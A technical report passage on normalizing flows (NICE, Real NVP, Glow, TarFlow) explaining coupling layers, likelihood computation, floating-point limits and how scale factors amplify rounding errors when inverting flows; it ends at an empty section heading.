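# Invertibility and numerical stability of coupling-layer normalizing flows

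## What a normalizing flow computes and how computers round

A normalizing flow is a generative model that learns the probability distribution of data, such as photographs, from examples. It uses an invertible function F, built from neural networks, to turn each data point x into a latent point z, a list of as many numbers as x contains. Training adjusts F so that the latent points of real data look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, that is, like independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Because F is invertible, each latent point belongs to exactly one data point.

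To sample from a flow, a program draws Gaussian noise z and applies the inverse of F, which yields a new data point. To evaluate a density, it applies F to a given x and computes how probable the model makes that x. Few other generative models can do both exactly. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) point out in *Glow* that variational autoencoders infer latent points only approximately and optimize a lower bound on the likelihood, while generative adversarial networks have no encoder to map data to latent points.

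In this report, the forward direction runs from data to noise, and the inverse direction from noise to data. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019), a standard review, and *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) use the opposite convention.

Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) began this line of models with *NICE*, which built F from coupling layers that shift one part of the input by an amount computed from the other part. *Density Estimation Using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) let the layers multiply as well as add, and Glow added learned mixing of the image channels in 2018. Flows then lost ground to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, attributes the limits of flows to the invertibility requirement, which restricts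 the design and makes high resolutions computationally demanding. Flows became competitive again with TarFlow, which Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*. TarFlow uses transformers, the networks behind large language models, and generates images close in quality to those of diffusion models. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scaled the design to a text-to-image model with 3.8 billion parameters, and *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) traces its extension to video. In October 2026, *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still described TarFlow as the state of the art among flows. All these newer models scale and shift each piece of an image by amounts computed from earlier pieces, so they still use the arithmetic of Real NVP and have its numerical problems.

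### The change-of-variables formula

Density evaluation rests on one formula:

log p_X(x) = log p_Z(F(x)) + log |det J_F(x)|

Here p_X is the density that the model assigns to data and p_Z is the Gaussian density of the noise. The Jacobian J_F(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at x, and it describes how F moves points near x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which F scales the volume of a tiny region around x. The logarithm of that factor is the log-determinant.

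A one-dimensional example shows both terms. Suppose x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and let F(x) = x/2. Then z follows a standard Gaussian, and the Jacobian is 1/2. At x = 2, the latent point is z = 1, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.242. Multiplying by 1/2 gives 0.121, which is the density of x at 2. In logarithms, the sum is −1.419 − 0.693 = −2.112.

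The factor 1/2 is needed because F moves probability without creating or destroying any. F maps the interval from 1.99 to 2.01, of width 0.02, to the interval from 0.995 to 1.005, of width 0.01. Both intervals must hold the same probability, about 0.0024, so the density over the wider one must be half as high. Papamakarios and colleagues give the same argument for small volumes in any number of dimensions. Without the factor, the formula for the density of x would integrate to 2 instead of 1.

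A practical flow chains many layers. The Jacobian determinant of the chain is the product of the layers' determinants, so the log-determinants add up. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and computing a general determinant of that size takes on the order of 10¹⁰ operations per image per layer. Flow designers therefore choose layers with a triangular Jacobian, whose determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

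### Training by maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters of F to make the average of log p_X(x) over the training examples as large as possible. With a standard Gaussian for the noise, and leaving out a constant, this amounts to minimizing

½‖F(x)‖² − log |det J_F(x)|

averaged over the data. Zhai and colleagues read the two terms as opposing forces. The first pulls latent points towards the origin. The second keeps F from collapsing, since it rewards a map that spreads neighbouring inputs apart.

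In the one-dimensional example, let F(x) = a·x with a unknown and positive. The average of x² is 4, so the loss is 2a² − log a. Its derivative, 4a − 1/a, is zero at a = 1/2, the correct value. Without the logarithm, the best choice would be a = 0, which sends all data to a single point and has no inverse. Dinh and colleagues explain in the NICE paper that contracting the data can raise the likelihood of the transformed data, and that the determinant offsets this gain.

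### Integer pixels and bits per dimension

Digital images do not quite fit this scheme, because their pixel values are integers, usually from 0 to 255. A continuous density can put a narrow spike on each integer. A spike of width 0.001 can reach a density of 1,000, and as the spikes narrow, the likelihood grows without bound even if the model has learned nothing about images. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) warn in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that this can happen even on test data.

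The usual cure is dequantization: add to each pixel value a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that a 17 becomes some number between 17 and 18. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still calls this standard practice. Theis and colleagues explain why it works. Let P(x) be the total probability that the continuous model gives to all noisy versions x + u of an integer image x:

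P(x) = ∫ p_X(x + u) du, with each coordinate of u between 0 and 1

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log p_X(x + u) over the noise is at most log P(x). Since P(x) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the training objective on noisy data cannot exceed 0. Spikes in the density no longer improve the objective, because they leave most noisy versions of the image with almost no density.

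The same argument supplies the usual score. An ideal lossless compressor that uses the model needs −log₂ P(x) bits for the image x. Dividing by the number of values D gives bits per dimension, where lower is better. In practice authors usually report the bound

bits per dimension ≤ −(1/D) · average of log₂ p_X(x + u)

A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values scores 8. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, Real NVP scored 3.49, which corresponds to about 1,340 bytes for an image that takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed. Glow reached 3.35, and *Flow++* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reached 3.08. On the harder ImageNet collection at 64 × 64 pixels, Real NVP scored 3.98, Glow 3.81, Flow++ 3.69 and TarFlow 2.99.

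Pixel scaling and the shape of the noise both affect these numbers. Many programs first divide pixel values by 256, which makes every density 256 times higher per dimension, so the score needs a correction of log₂ 256 = 8 bits per dimension. Kingma and Dhariwal include this as a constant in their loss. With uniform noise, the model must fit a flat density with abrupt edges over each unit cube, which is hard for a smooth neural network. Ho and colleagues instead trained a second flow to choose the noise, and found that returning to uniform noise worsened the score by about 0.127 bits per dimension in models trained for 400 epochs. For generating images rather than scoring them, TarFlow uses wider Gaussian noise, and *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains one such model over a range of noise levels.

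### Floating-point numbers

The formulas above assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of significant bits, and an exponent that sets the scale. When a result falls between two floating-point numbers, the computer rounds it to the nearer one. The rounding unit is the largest relative error this rounding can cause when the result is within the format's normal range.

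| Format | Significant bits | Rounding unit | Decimal digits, roughly | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| float32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Neural networks mostly run in float32 or, to save memory and time, in bfloat16, which has the same exponent range as float32 but only a third as many significant bits.

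Because the error is relative, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. In float32 the gap is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ just above 1 and about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ near 1,000. The gap reaches 2 at 16,777,216, so adding 1 to that number leaves it unchanged. The same happens in bfloat16 at 256.

Adding a small number to a large one loses digits of the small one. If x = 0.001234567, the float32 number nearest to x + 1,000 is about 1000.00122070. Subtracting 1,000 again returns 0.00122070, which is off by 1.1 percent. The subtraction was exact, so all of the error comes from the addition, which rounded away the last digits of x. A coupling layer adds a shift in one direction and subtracts it in the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) identifies sums of numbers on different scales as the source of the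 layer's rounding errors.

Rounding also depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Ho and colleagues report that their ImageNet results were 0.01 bits per dimension worse on one type of graphics hardware than on another. They give no cause, but a different order of addition may explain it. The difference is tiny compared with the gaps between models, but it adds up to more than 100 bits for a 64 × 64 image.

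Two special values mark results that a format cannot hold. Inf, for infinity, appears when a result exceeds the largest number or when a program divides a nonzero number by zero. NaN, "not a number", stands for results with no sensible value, such as Inf − Inf or 0 × Inf. Nearly every later operation on a NaN also gives NaN, so one bad value can spoil a whole image. The exponential function reaches Inf quickly because the largest float32 number is about e^88.7. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) notes that the exponential in TarFlow's scaling step overflows once its argument approaches 88 in size. Float32 results much below 10⁻³⁸ lose precision and then become zero, which has no reciprocal.

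### Lipschitz constants, singular values and the condition number

How much harm a rounding error does depends on how strongly later steps stretch it. A map F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖

holds for all pairs of points a and b. In words, F never stretches a distance by more than the factor L. A map is bi-Lipschitz if both it and its inverse have a finite Lipschitz constant.

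Multiplying a point in the plane by the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.001 doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second a thousandfold, so this map turns a circle of radius 1 into a thin ellipse with half-axes 2 and 0.001. Those two factors are the singular values of the matrix, and the larger one, 2, is the map's Lipschitz constant. The inverse map has singular values 0.5 and 1,000, so its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. An error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the second coordinate of z therefore becomes an error of 6 × 10⁻⁵ in x. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 2,000 for both the map and its inverse.

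The determinant does not measure how much a map or its inverse can magnify errors. Its absolute value is the product of the singular values, so large and small singular values can cancel. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1,000 and 0.001 has determinant 1 and log-determinant 0, the same as the identity map, but its condition number is a million. A flow can therefore have a log-determinant of 0 at a point where its inverse magnifies some errors a thousandfold.

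For a nonlinear map, the singular values are those of the Jacobian, and they vary from point to point. The Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value over all points, if there is a largest one. The function x + x³ has a Lipschitz constant on every bounded interval but not on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit.

### Invertible on paper, invertible in a computer

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps the real line one-to-one onto the numbers between −1 and 1, and its inverse has a simple closed formula. In exact arithmetic, the inverse recovers every input, but rounding in float32 can change the result. For the input 8, tanh(8) is very close to 1, and rounding moves it by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The inverse stretches distances there by a factor of about 2.2 million, so the input comes back as 7.97. For the input 10, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, and the inverse returns Inf.

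Behrmann and colleagues call a network with this defect analytically invertible but numerically non-invertible. They say the inverse explodes when its singular values can become arbitrarily large. The defect can be tested directly by measuring the round-trip error, which is the distance between an input and its reconstruction after a forward pass and an inverse pass. Maximum-likelihood training doesn't include this test. Papamakarios and colleagues observe that fitting a flow to data requires only the map from data to noise and its Jacobian determinant, while sampling requires the opposite map. The loss can therefore fall steadily while the inverse deteriorates, and Behrmann and colleagues found that the failures in their experiments were not immediately apparent during training.

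## How coupling layers give an exact inverse and likelihood

A flow needs layers that a program can invert and whose Jacobian determinants take little computation. An ordinary neural network meets neither requirement. The Jacobian of a network that maps d numbers to d numbers has d² entries, and automatic differentiation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, needs about d passes to fill them in. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072, so the Jacobian takes about 3,072 passes. Computing the determinant then takes roughly 10¹⁰ operations, a number that grows as d³.

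Inverting the network is even harder. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number with 0, so two different inputs can produce the same output, in which case the network has no inverse. When an inverse does exist, it rarely has a formula, so a program has to approximate it through repeated corrections.

One way to get an exact inverse and likelihood is to build the whole network from triangular weight matrices and invertible activation functions. Dinh and colleagues considered this in the NICE paper but rejected it because it leaves little to choose beyond the depth and the activation function. They instead placed an unrestricted network inside a layer so that it never has to be inverted.

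### The additive layer of NICE

Split the d coordinates of the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. An additive coupling layer keeps x₁ and adds to x₂ a shift t(x₁), which a neural network computes from x₁:

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁)

The inverse subtracts the same shift:

x₁ = y₁
x₂ = y₂ − t(y₁)

This works because y₁ is a copy of x₁, so running t on y₁ gives the same shift as before. Inverting the layer doesn't require inverting t, so t can be any function with the right number of inputs and outputs. For the MNIST handwritten digits, Dinh and colleagues used networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

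The determinant of this layer is 1 whatever t computes. For a fixed x₁, the layer shifts all values of x₂ by the same amount, which can change the shape of a region but not its volume. A stack of additive layers also preserves volume, but most data need a change in volume to become standard Gaussian noise. NICE therefore ends with a layer that multiplies each coordinate by its own learned positive number. These numbers are the same for every input, so the log-determinant of the whole model is constant. A large number means that the data vary little in that coordinate, since the layer has to stretch it to match the spread of the noise.

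The NICE paper also mentions layers that multiply x₂ by a function of x₁, but it uses addition for numerical stability, on the grounds that an additive layer with a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

### The affine layer of Real NVP

Two years later, Real NVP added the multiplication. A second network output, s(x₁), sets a positive scale factor for each coordinate of x₂ through a function g, which in Real NVP is the exponential:

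y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ ⊙ g(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The inverse subtracts the shift and divides by the scale factors:

x₁ = y₁
x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) / g(s(y₁))

Again, a program only has to evaluate s and t, not invert them. Both passes do the same work, so drawing a sample takes about as much computation as evaluating a density. Kingma and Dhariwal report that their largest Glow model, which uses the same kind of structure, generates a 256 × 256 image in about 130 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card.

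A layer with two coordinates shows the arithmetic. Let the input be x = (1, 2), and let s(x₁) = x₁² − 3 and t(x₁) = 0.5. Neither function has an inverse: s gives −2 for both 1 and −1, and t gives 0.5 for everything. At x₁ = 1 the scale factor is e⁻² ≈ 0.1353, so

y₂ = 2 × 0.1353 + 0.5 = 0.7707

and the output is (1, 0.7707). To undo the layer, a program reads off y₁ = 1, computes s = −2 and t = 0.5 again, and finds

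x₂ = (0.7707 − 0.5) / 0.1353 = 2

More precisely, y₂ is 0.7706706. If the program stores only 0.7707, the inverse returns about 2.0002, because dividing by 0.1353 makes the rounding error 7.4 times as large.

The Jacobian of an affine layer has four blocks:

| | Derivative with respect to x₁ | Derivative with respect to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Of y₁ | identity matrix | 0 |
| Of y₂ | B | diagonal matrix of the scale factors g(s(x₁)) |

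The upper right block is zero because y₁ does not depend on x₂. The lower right block is diagonal because each coordinate of y₂ depends on only one coordinate of x₂, the one in the same position. All the derivatives of s and t are in B, which can be as complicated as the networks themselves. Since the whole matrix is triangular, its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, and B plays no part in it. The ones from the identity matrix contribute nothing to the logarithm, which leaves

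log |det J| = Σⱼ log g(sⱼ(x₁))

where j runs over the changed coordinates. With g = exp, this is simply the sum of the outputs of s. The program has already computed those numbers in order to apply the layer, so the determinant costs only a few additions in place of the 10¹⁰ operations above.

In the example, B is the derivative of x₂ · exp(x₁² − 3) + 0.5 with respect to x₁, which is 2 × 0.1353 × 2 ≈ 0.541. The Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0.541, 0.135), so its determinant is 0.135 and its log-determinant is −2. If this layer were the whole flow, the latent point would be (1, 0.7707), where the log density of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is −2.635. The log density of x would then be −2.635 − 2 = −4.635. This result doesn't depend on the value 0.541, but the Jacobian's singular values do, and they affect how errors grow.

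The algebra proves that the formula for the inverse is correct, but it places no limit on 1/g, the factor by which the formula multiplies errors, so invertibility does not imply numerical stability. Dinh and colleagues call the transformations of Real NVP "stably invertible", and *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a physics paper on simulated particle detectors, still attributes numerical stability to Real NVP on the grounds that the layer stays invertible even though s and t are not.

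### Alternating the halves

A single coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so designers stack layers that swap the roles of the halves. Suppose a second layer follows the one in the example. It keeps 0.7707 and uses s = 1 and t = −1 to change the other value from 1 to 1 × e¹ − 1 ≈ 1.718. The log-determinants of the two layers add up to −2 + 1 = −1.

A program has to undo the layers in reverse order because inverting each layer requires the result of the layer undone just before it. Here, it first recovers (1.718 + 1) / 2.718 = 1, then uses that value to compute s = −2 and t = 0.5 for the earlier layer.

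Two layers change every coordinate, but they do not let every coordinate influence every other. After the first layer, each coordinate in the second half depends on all of x₁ but, within x₂, only on itself. The second layer changes the first half using the whole updated second half, so the first half now depends on every input coordinate. A third layer is needed to do the same for the second half. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a flow needs at least three coupling layers, and they generally used four.

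Some designs combine two coupling layers in one block. In Heidelberg University's *Analyzing Inverse Problems with Invertible Neural Networks*, each block changes one half of its input using the other half, then changes the other half using the new values. The inverse undoes these two steps in reverse order. For data with no spatial structure, the Heidelberg group assigns coordinates to the halves at random, with a different assignment for each layer. Each layer's assignment stays fixed once chosen because the inverse has to use the same one.

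### Masks and the multi-scale design

For images, Real NVP describes the split with a mask b, an array of ones and zeros in the shape of the image. The layer keeps the values where b is 1 and changes those where b is 0:

y = b ⊙ x + (1 − b) ⊙ (x ⊙ exp(s(b ⊙ x)) + t(b ⊙ x))

The networks receive b ⊙ x, in which zeros replace the values to be changed, so s and t depend only on values the inverse can take directly from the output.

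Real NVP uses two kinds of mask. A checkerboard mask leaves every other pixel unchanged, so each pixel the layer changes has unchanged pixels above, below and on both sides. Nearby pixels tend to be similar, so these neighbours are a good basis for choosing the scale and shift. A channel mask leaves half of the channels unchanged. Channels are the separate arrays of numbers that make up an image, such as its red, green and blue values.

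Since a colour image has only three channels, Real NVP first applies a squeeze, which turns each 2 × 2 square of pixels into one position with four times as many channels. A 32 × 32 × 3 array becomes a 16 × 16 × 12 array. The squeeze only rearranges numbers, so it is exactly invertible and its log-determinant is 0.

Real NVP sets aside half of the values as finished latent coordinates at the end of each stage except the last, because passing all 3,072 values through every layer would take a lot of memory and computation. Each of these earlier stages applies three layers with checkerboard masks, a squeeze, and three layers with channel masks. In the 32 × 32 example, the first stage sets aside 1,536 values and passes the rest to the next stage as a 16 × 16 × 6 array. The last stage consists of four layers with checkerboard masks.

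To generate an image, a program draws noise for all the latent coordinates and runs the last stage backwards. It joins the result with the noise for the values set aside one stage earlier, runs that stage backwards, and continues until it has a full image. The log-determinant is still the sum of the log-determinants of all the layers. According to Dinh and colleagues, setting values aside early also helps training because it spreads the loss over the network instead of applying it only at the end.

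### Normalization and channel mixing in Glow

Deep stacks of affine layers are hard to train. Dinh and colleagues found that batch normalization allowed more layers and reduced the instability that often arises when a network learns scale parameters. Batch normalization subtracts μ from each value and divides the result by √(σ² + ε), where μ and σ² are estimates of the mean and variance from recent training batches and ε is a small constant. The inverse multiplies by √(σ² + ε) and adds μ. The log-determinant is minus half the sum of log(σ² + ε).

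For Glow, Kingma and Dhariwal replaced batch normalization with activation normalization, or actnorm, because estimates of the mean and variance are noisy in small batches, and large images left room for only one image per graphics processor. Actnorm multiplies each channel by a number u and adds a number v. The initial values of u and v give every channel mean 0 and variance 1 on the first batch. After that, u and v are trained like other parameters.

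Glow also needs a way to change which channels a coupling layer leaves unchanged. Real NVP uses a fixed pattern equivalent to reversing the channel order. Glow instead learns a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the c channel values at each pixel by the same c × c matrix W. Reordering the channels is the special case where W has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

A step of Glow consists of an actnorm layer, a 1×1 convolution and a coupling layer, in that order. For an image with h rows and w columns, their formulas are:

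| Layer | Forward | Inverse | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actnorm | y = u ⊙ x + v at each pixel | x = (y − v) / u | h · w · sum of log abs(u) |
| 1×1 convolution | y = Wx at each pixel | x = W⁻¹y | h · w · log abs(det W) |
| Affine coupling | y₂ = x₂ ⊙ g(s(x₁)) + t(x₁) | x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) / g(s(y₁)) | sum of log g(s(x₁)) |

Computing the determinant of W takes on the order of c³ operations, which is practical because c is small. For 12 channels, c³ is 1,728. Kingma and Dhariwal also give a version that stores W as a product of a fixed permutation and two triangular matrices, so the log-determinant is again a sum over a diagonal. This version made little difference to the running time of their models. They initialize W as a random rotation, which has a log-determinant of 0 and a condition number of 1, but training can change both.

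In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the learned mixing gave better likelihoods than reversing the channels or shuffling them in a fixed random order, with both additive and affine coupling layers. It added about 7 percent to the running time. The full CIFAR-10 model has three stages of 32 steps, or 96 coupling layers, each containing a network of three convolutional layers.

Affine layers learned faster than additive ones in the same tests, and Kingma and Dhariwal used them for all their benchmark scores. However, the high-resolution faces and bedrooms Glow became known for came from models with additive layers, so "Glow" can refer to two designs with different numerical behaviour. The additive version changes volume by the same factor for every image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) uses this property in a constant-volume Glow. Its coupling layers have no scale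 factors, so only the weights of the 1×1 convolutions affect the log-determinant, and these weights do not depend on the input.

### Scale functions

The function g must never be zero, because the inverse divides by it. Designers can otherwise choose g freely, and their choice determines how small or large a scale factor can become. Behrmann and colleagues name the exponential and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), as the common choices.

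In the Glow paper, the scale factor is the exponential of the network output, so it can be arbitrarily large or close to zero. Glow's code computes sigmoid(s + 2) instead, according to the documentation of TFGENZOO, a software library for flows. This factor is always below 1, so the coupling layers can only shrink coordinates in the forward direction, and any expansion has to come from the actnorm layers and the 1×1 convolutions. Kingma and Dhariwal initialize the last layer of each network to zero, so a coupling layer with an exponential scale starts as the identity map, but one with the sigmoid starts with a scale factor of 0.88.

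The scale factor in the Real NVP formula is a plain exponential, but in the experiments Dinh and colleagues computed the exponent as a hyperbolic tangent multiplied by a learned number a. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the scale factor lies between e⁻ᵃ and eᵃ. This range bounds the scale factor in any trained model, but it isn't fixed in advance because training can increase a. They also added a small penalty on the learned scale parameters.

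Later users have limited the scale factor by hand. The Heidelberg University group warns that direct division can cause numerical problems, so it uses the exponential and clips extreme values of s. In *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index*, a method for planning power systems under uncertainty, Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues (2026) pass the network output s through softplus, log(1 + eˢ), add 0.001 and cap the result at 3. They apply this factor from noise to data, so in that direction it can magnify an error within one changed coordinate by at most a factor of three.

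| Scale function | Used in | Possible values | Value at s = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(s) | Glow paper | above 0, no upper limit | 0.000045 |
| exp(a · tanh(s)) | Real NVP experiments | e⁻ᵃ to eᵃ | 0.37 if a = 1 |
| sigmoid(s + 2) | Glow code | 0 to 1 | 0.00034 |
| softplus(s) + 0.001, at most 3 | Wedemeyer and colleagues | 0.001 to 3 | 0.00105 |

At s = −10, the inverse multiplies by about 22,000 with the plain exponential, but by only 2.7 with the Real NVP version at a = 1. Later designs use spline or residual layers instead of the affine formula.

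### Autoregressive flows and TarFlow

A coupling layer lets half of the coordinates determine the scale and shift of the other half. An autoregressive flow takes the coordinates in order and lets all the earlier ones determine the scale and shift of the next:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · exp(−αᵢ)

Here μᵢ and αᵢ are network outputs that depend only on x₁ to xᵢ₋₁. The subscripts now index single coordinates. Multiplying out the bracket gives the affine step again, with scale factor exp(−αᵢ) and shift −μᵢ · exp(−αᵢ). The Jacobian is triangular because no zᵢ depends on a later coordinate of x, and the log-determinant is minus the sum of the αᵢ. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) shows that a coupling layer is the special case in which μ and α are zero for the first half of the coordinates and, for the second half, depend only on the first half.

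The inverse is xᵢ = zᵢ · exp(αᵢ) + μᵢ. In the forward direction all of x is known, so one pass through the network yields every μᵢ and αᵢ. The inverse direction has to compute x one coordinate at a time, because μᵢ and αᵢ depend on x₁ through xᵢ₋₁. For D coordinates, evaluating a density therefore takes one pass and generating a sample takes D, whereas a coupling layer needs one pass for either task. Inverse autoregressive flows compute μᵢ and αᵢ from the earlier noise coordinates instead, which makes sampling fast but makes the density of a given data point slow to compute.

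TarFlow applies the autoregressive formula to image patches. Its model for 64 × 64 images cuts each image into 1,024 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, with 12 numbers per patch. The first patch passes through unchanged. For each later patch, a transformer computes 12 values of μ and 12 of α, with a mask that makes them depend only on earlier patches. This keeps the Jacobian triangular. The full model repeats this transformation in eight blocks, so computing a density takes eight passes through a transformer, but generating a sample takes 1,023 sequential steps in each block, or 8,184 in total.

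The patch order reverses from one block to the next, for much the same reason that coupling layers swap halves. With a single block, each patch follows a Gaussian distribution given the earlier patches, because the layer only scales and shifts Gaussian noise. Zhai and colleagues found that such a model generated images no better than random guesses, while two blocks worked much better. According to Gu and colleagues, the second block helps because two blocks in opposite orders turn each of these Gaussians into a mixture of infinitely many, which can approximate any continuous density. The exception is the last coordinate in the order, which remains a single Gaussian unless a third block is added.

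*Normalizing Flow Maps* adapts this step to flows that move images between any two noise levels. One of its variants multiplies μ and α by the difference between the levels, so when the levels are equal, every scale factor is 1, every shift is 0, and the layer does not change the image.

Zhai and colleagues also measured how much the ordering and the scaling each contribute by comparing TarFlow with two variants on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, using similar amounts of training compute. They scored each model by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. They tested each model with and without guidance, a technique that steers samples towards the requested class.

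| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| TarFlow | 25.3 | 5.7 |
| Coupling layers in place of the autoregressive order | 50.3 | 20.4 |
| Autoregressive order, all scale factors fixed at 1 | 81.5 | 51.0 |

The version without scaling did worst, even though it could learn the variance of the noise to make up for its fixed volume. In this test of one architecture on one dataset, the scale factors, which also make the inverse fragile, mattered more to image quality than the autoregressive order.

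## How scale factors amplify rounding errors

The inverse of an affine coupling layer enlarges errors when it divides by a small scale factor. Errors can also grow through the half that the layer leaves unchanged, because the inverse recomputes the scale and shift from that half, and a small error there makes both slightly wrong.

### The error of one inverse step

Take a layer with one coordinate in each half and the scale factor g = exp(s). Its inverse is

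x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁))

Suppose a program holds y₁ + e₁ and y₂ + e₂ instead of y₁ and y₂, where e₁ and e₂ are small errors. The recovered x₁ is then off by e₁, because the layer copies that half. Differentiating the formula gives the approximate error in the recovered x₂:

error in x₂ ≈ e₂ / g − t′ · e₁ / g − s′ · x₂ · e₁

Here t′ and s′ are the derivatives of t and s at y₁.

| Term | Source of the error | Large when |
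|---|---|---|
| e₂ / g | wrong value in the changed half | g is small |
| t′ · e₁ / g | shift computed from a wrong y₁ | g is small or t is steep |
| s′ · x₂ · e₁ | scale computed from a wrong y₁ | x₂ is large or s is steep |

The earlier two-coordinate example had x = (1, 2), s(x₁) = x₁² − 3 and t = 0.5, which gave a scale factor of 0.1353. The inverse multiplies an error in y₂ by 7.4. An error of 10⁻⁶ in y₁ changes x₂ by 4 × 10⁻⁶, because s′ and x₂ both equal 2 and t is constant. If x₂ were 2,000, the factor for y₂ would still be 7.4, but the same error in y₁ would change x₂ by 0.004. A layer can therefore amplify errors strongly even where its scale factor is 1, if s changes quickly and the transformed half of the input is large.

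In an additive layer, g is 1 and s′ is 0, so the error in x₂ is e₂ − t′ · e₁. It involves no division and does not depend on x₂.

### The addition loses the digits

Numerical analysts model rounding errors by assuming that each arithmetic operation has a relative error of at most the rounding unit, u (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019, *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*).

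By this model, scaling alone is harmless. Multiplying x₂ by 0.001 and dividing by 0.001 again returns x₂ with a relative error of about two rounding units. The damage comes from adding the shift. The sum y₂ = g · x₂ + t carries a rounding error of up to u · |y₂|, and the inverse divides that error by g. Relative to x₂, the error is then up to

u · |g · x₂ + t| / |g · x₂|

With scale factor g = 0.001, x₂ = 1 and shift t = 1, the rounding error in the recovered x₂ can reach 1,001 rounding units, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ in float32. With t = 0, it can reach only one rounding unit. The inverse therefore loses digits when the scale factor is small and the shift is large compared with the scaled value.

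Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, encountered the same problem when they ran a neural network's training backwards to avoid storing its history. Each training step multiplies a running velocity by a number below 1, so each reversed step divides by that number. In fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, the multiplication discards the last digits. Dividing made these errors grow exponentially, and the reversed run ended far from the starting point and usually overflowed. They add that floating-point numbers only defer the loss to the addition step.

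Errors in the scale factor itself mostly cancel, because the inverse divides by the same inaccurate number that the forward pass multiplied by. A rounding error in s changes exp(s) by a relative amount that grows with the size of s, so at s = −20 the computed scale factor can be off by about 20 rounding units. This error does not cancel when y₁ differs in its last digits between the two passes, or when the chip adds numbers in a different order in the second pass.

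### Errors across many layers

An inverse pass starts with the last layer, so any error made there goes through the inverses of all the remaining layers, and each of them can amplify it. Suppose the coupling layers swap halves and dividing by the scale factor has enlarged an error in one half. The next inverse step computes its scale and shift from that half, so the error distorts them too.

Xu and Campbell (2023) give a general bound in *Embracing the chaos*. Let a computation run N steps in a row with Lipschitz constants K₁ to K_N, and let each step add an error of at most δ. Then

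total error ≤ δ · (1 + K_N + K_N·K_{N−1} + … + K_N·K_{N−1}·…·K₂)

The proof starts with the last step, which multiplies the incoming error by at most K_N and adds at most δ of new error. Applying the same argument to each earlier step gives the sum. Xu and Campbell define the forward direction as noise to data, but the bound holds for any chain of steps.

If every step doubles the existing error and adds a new one of up to δ, the total error after ten steps can reach 1,023 δ. In a deep flow, errors can grow large even if each layer stretches them much less. If the inverse of each of the 96 coupling layers in Glow's CIFAR-10 model stretched an error by a factor of 1.2, the total factor would be 1.2⁹⁶, or about 40 million. A float32 rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the latent point would become an error of about 2.4 in the image, which is more than the full range of pixel values if they run from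 −0.5 to 0.5.

The analysis by Behrmann and colleagues does not cover autoregressive flows such as TarFlow, but errors can build up inside a single autoregressive layer because the inverse uses each recovered coordinate to compute the next. For example, a layer can leave all scale factors at 1 and subtract a times the previous coordinate from each coordinate, so that zᵢ = xᵢ − a · xᵢ₋₁. Its inverse computes xᵢ = zᵢ + a · xᵢ₋₁, so each step multiplies an error in the first coordinate by a. TarFlow's model for 64 × 64 images has 1,024 patches. Over that many steps, the error grows about 26,000 times if a = 1.01 and shrinks to almost nothing if a = 0.99.

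### A scale factor of 0.1, repeated

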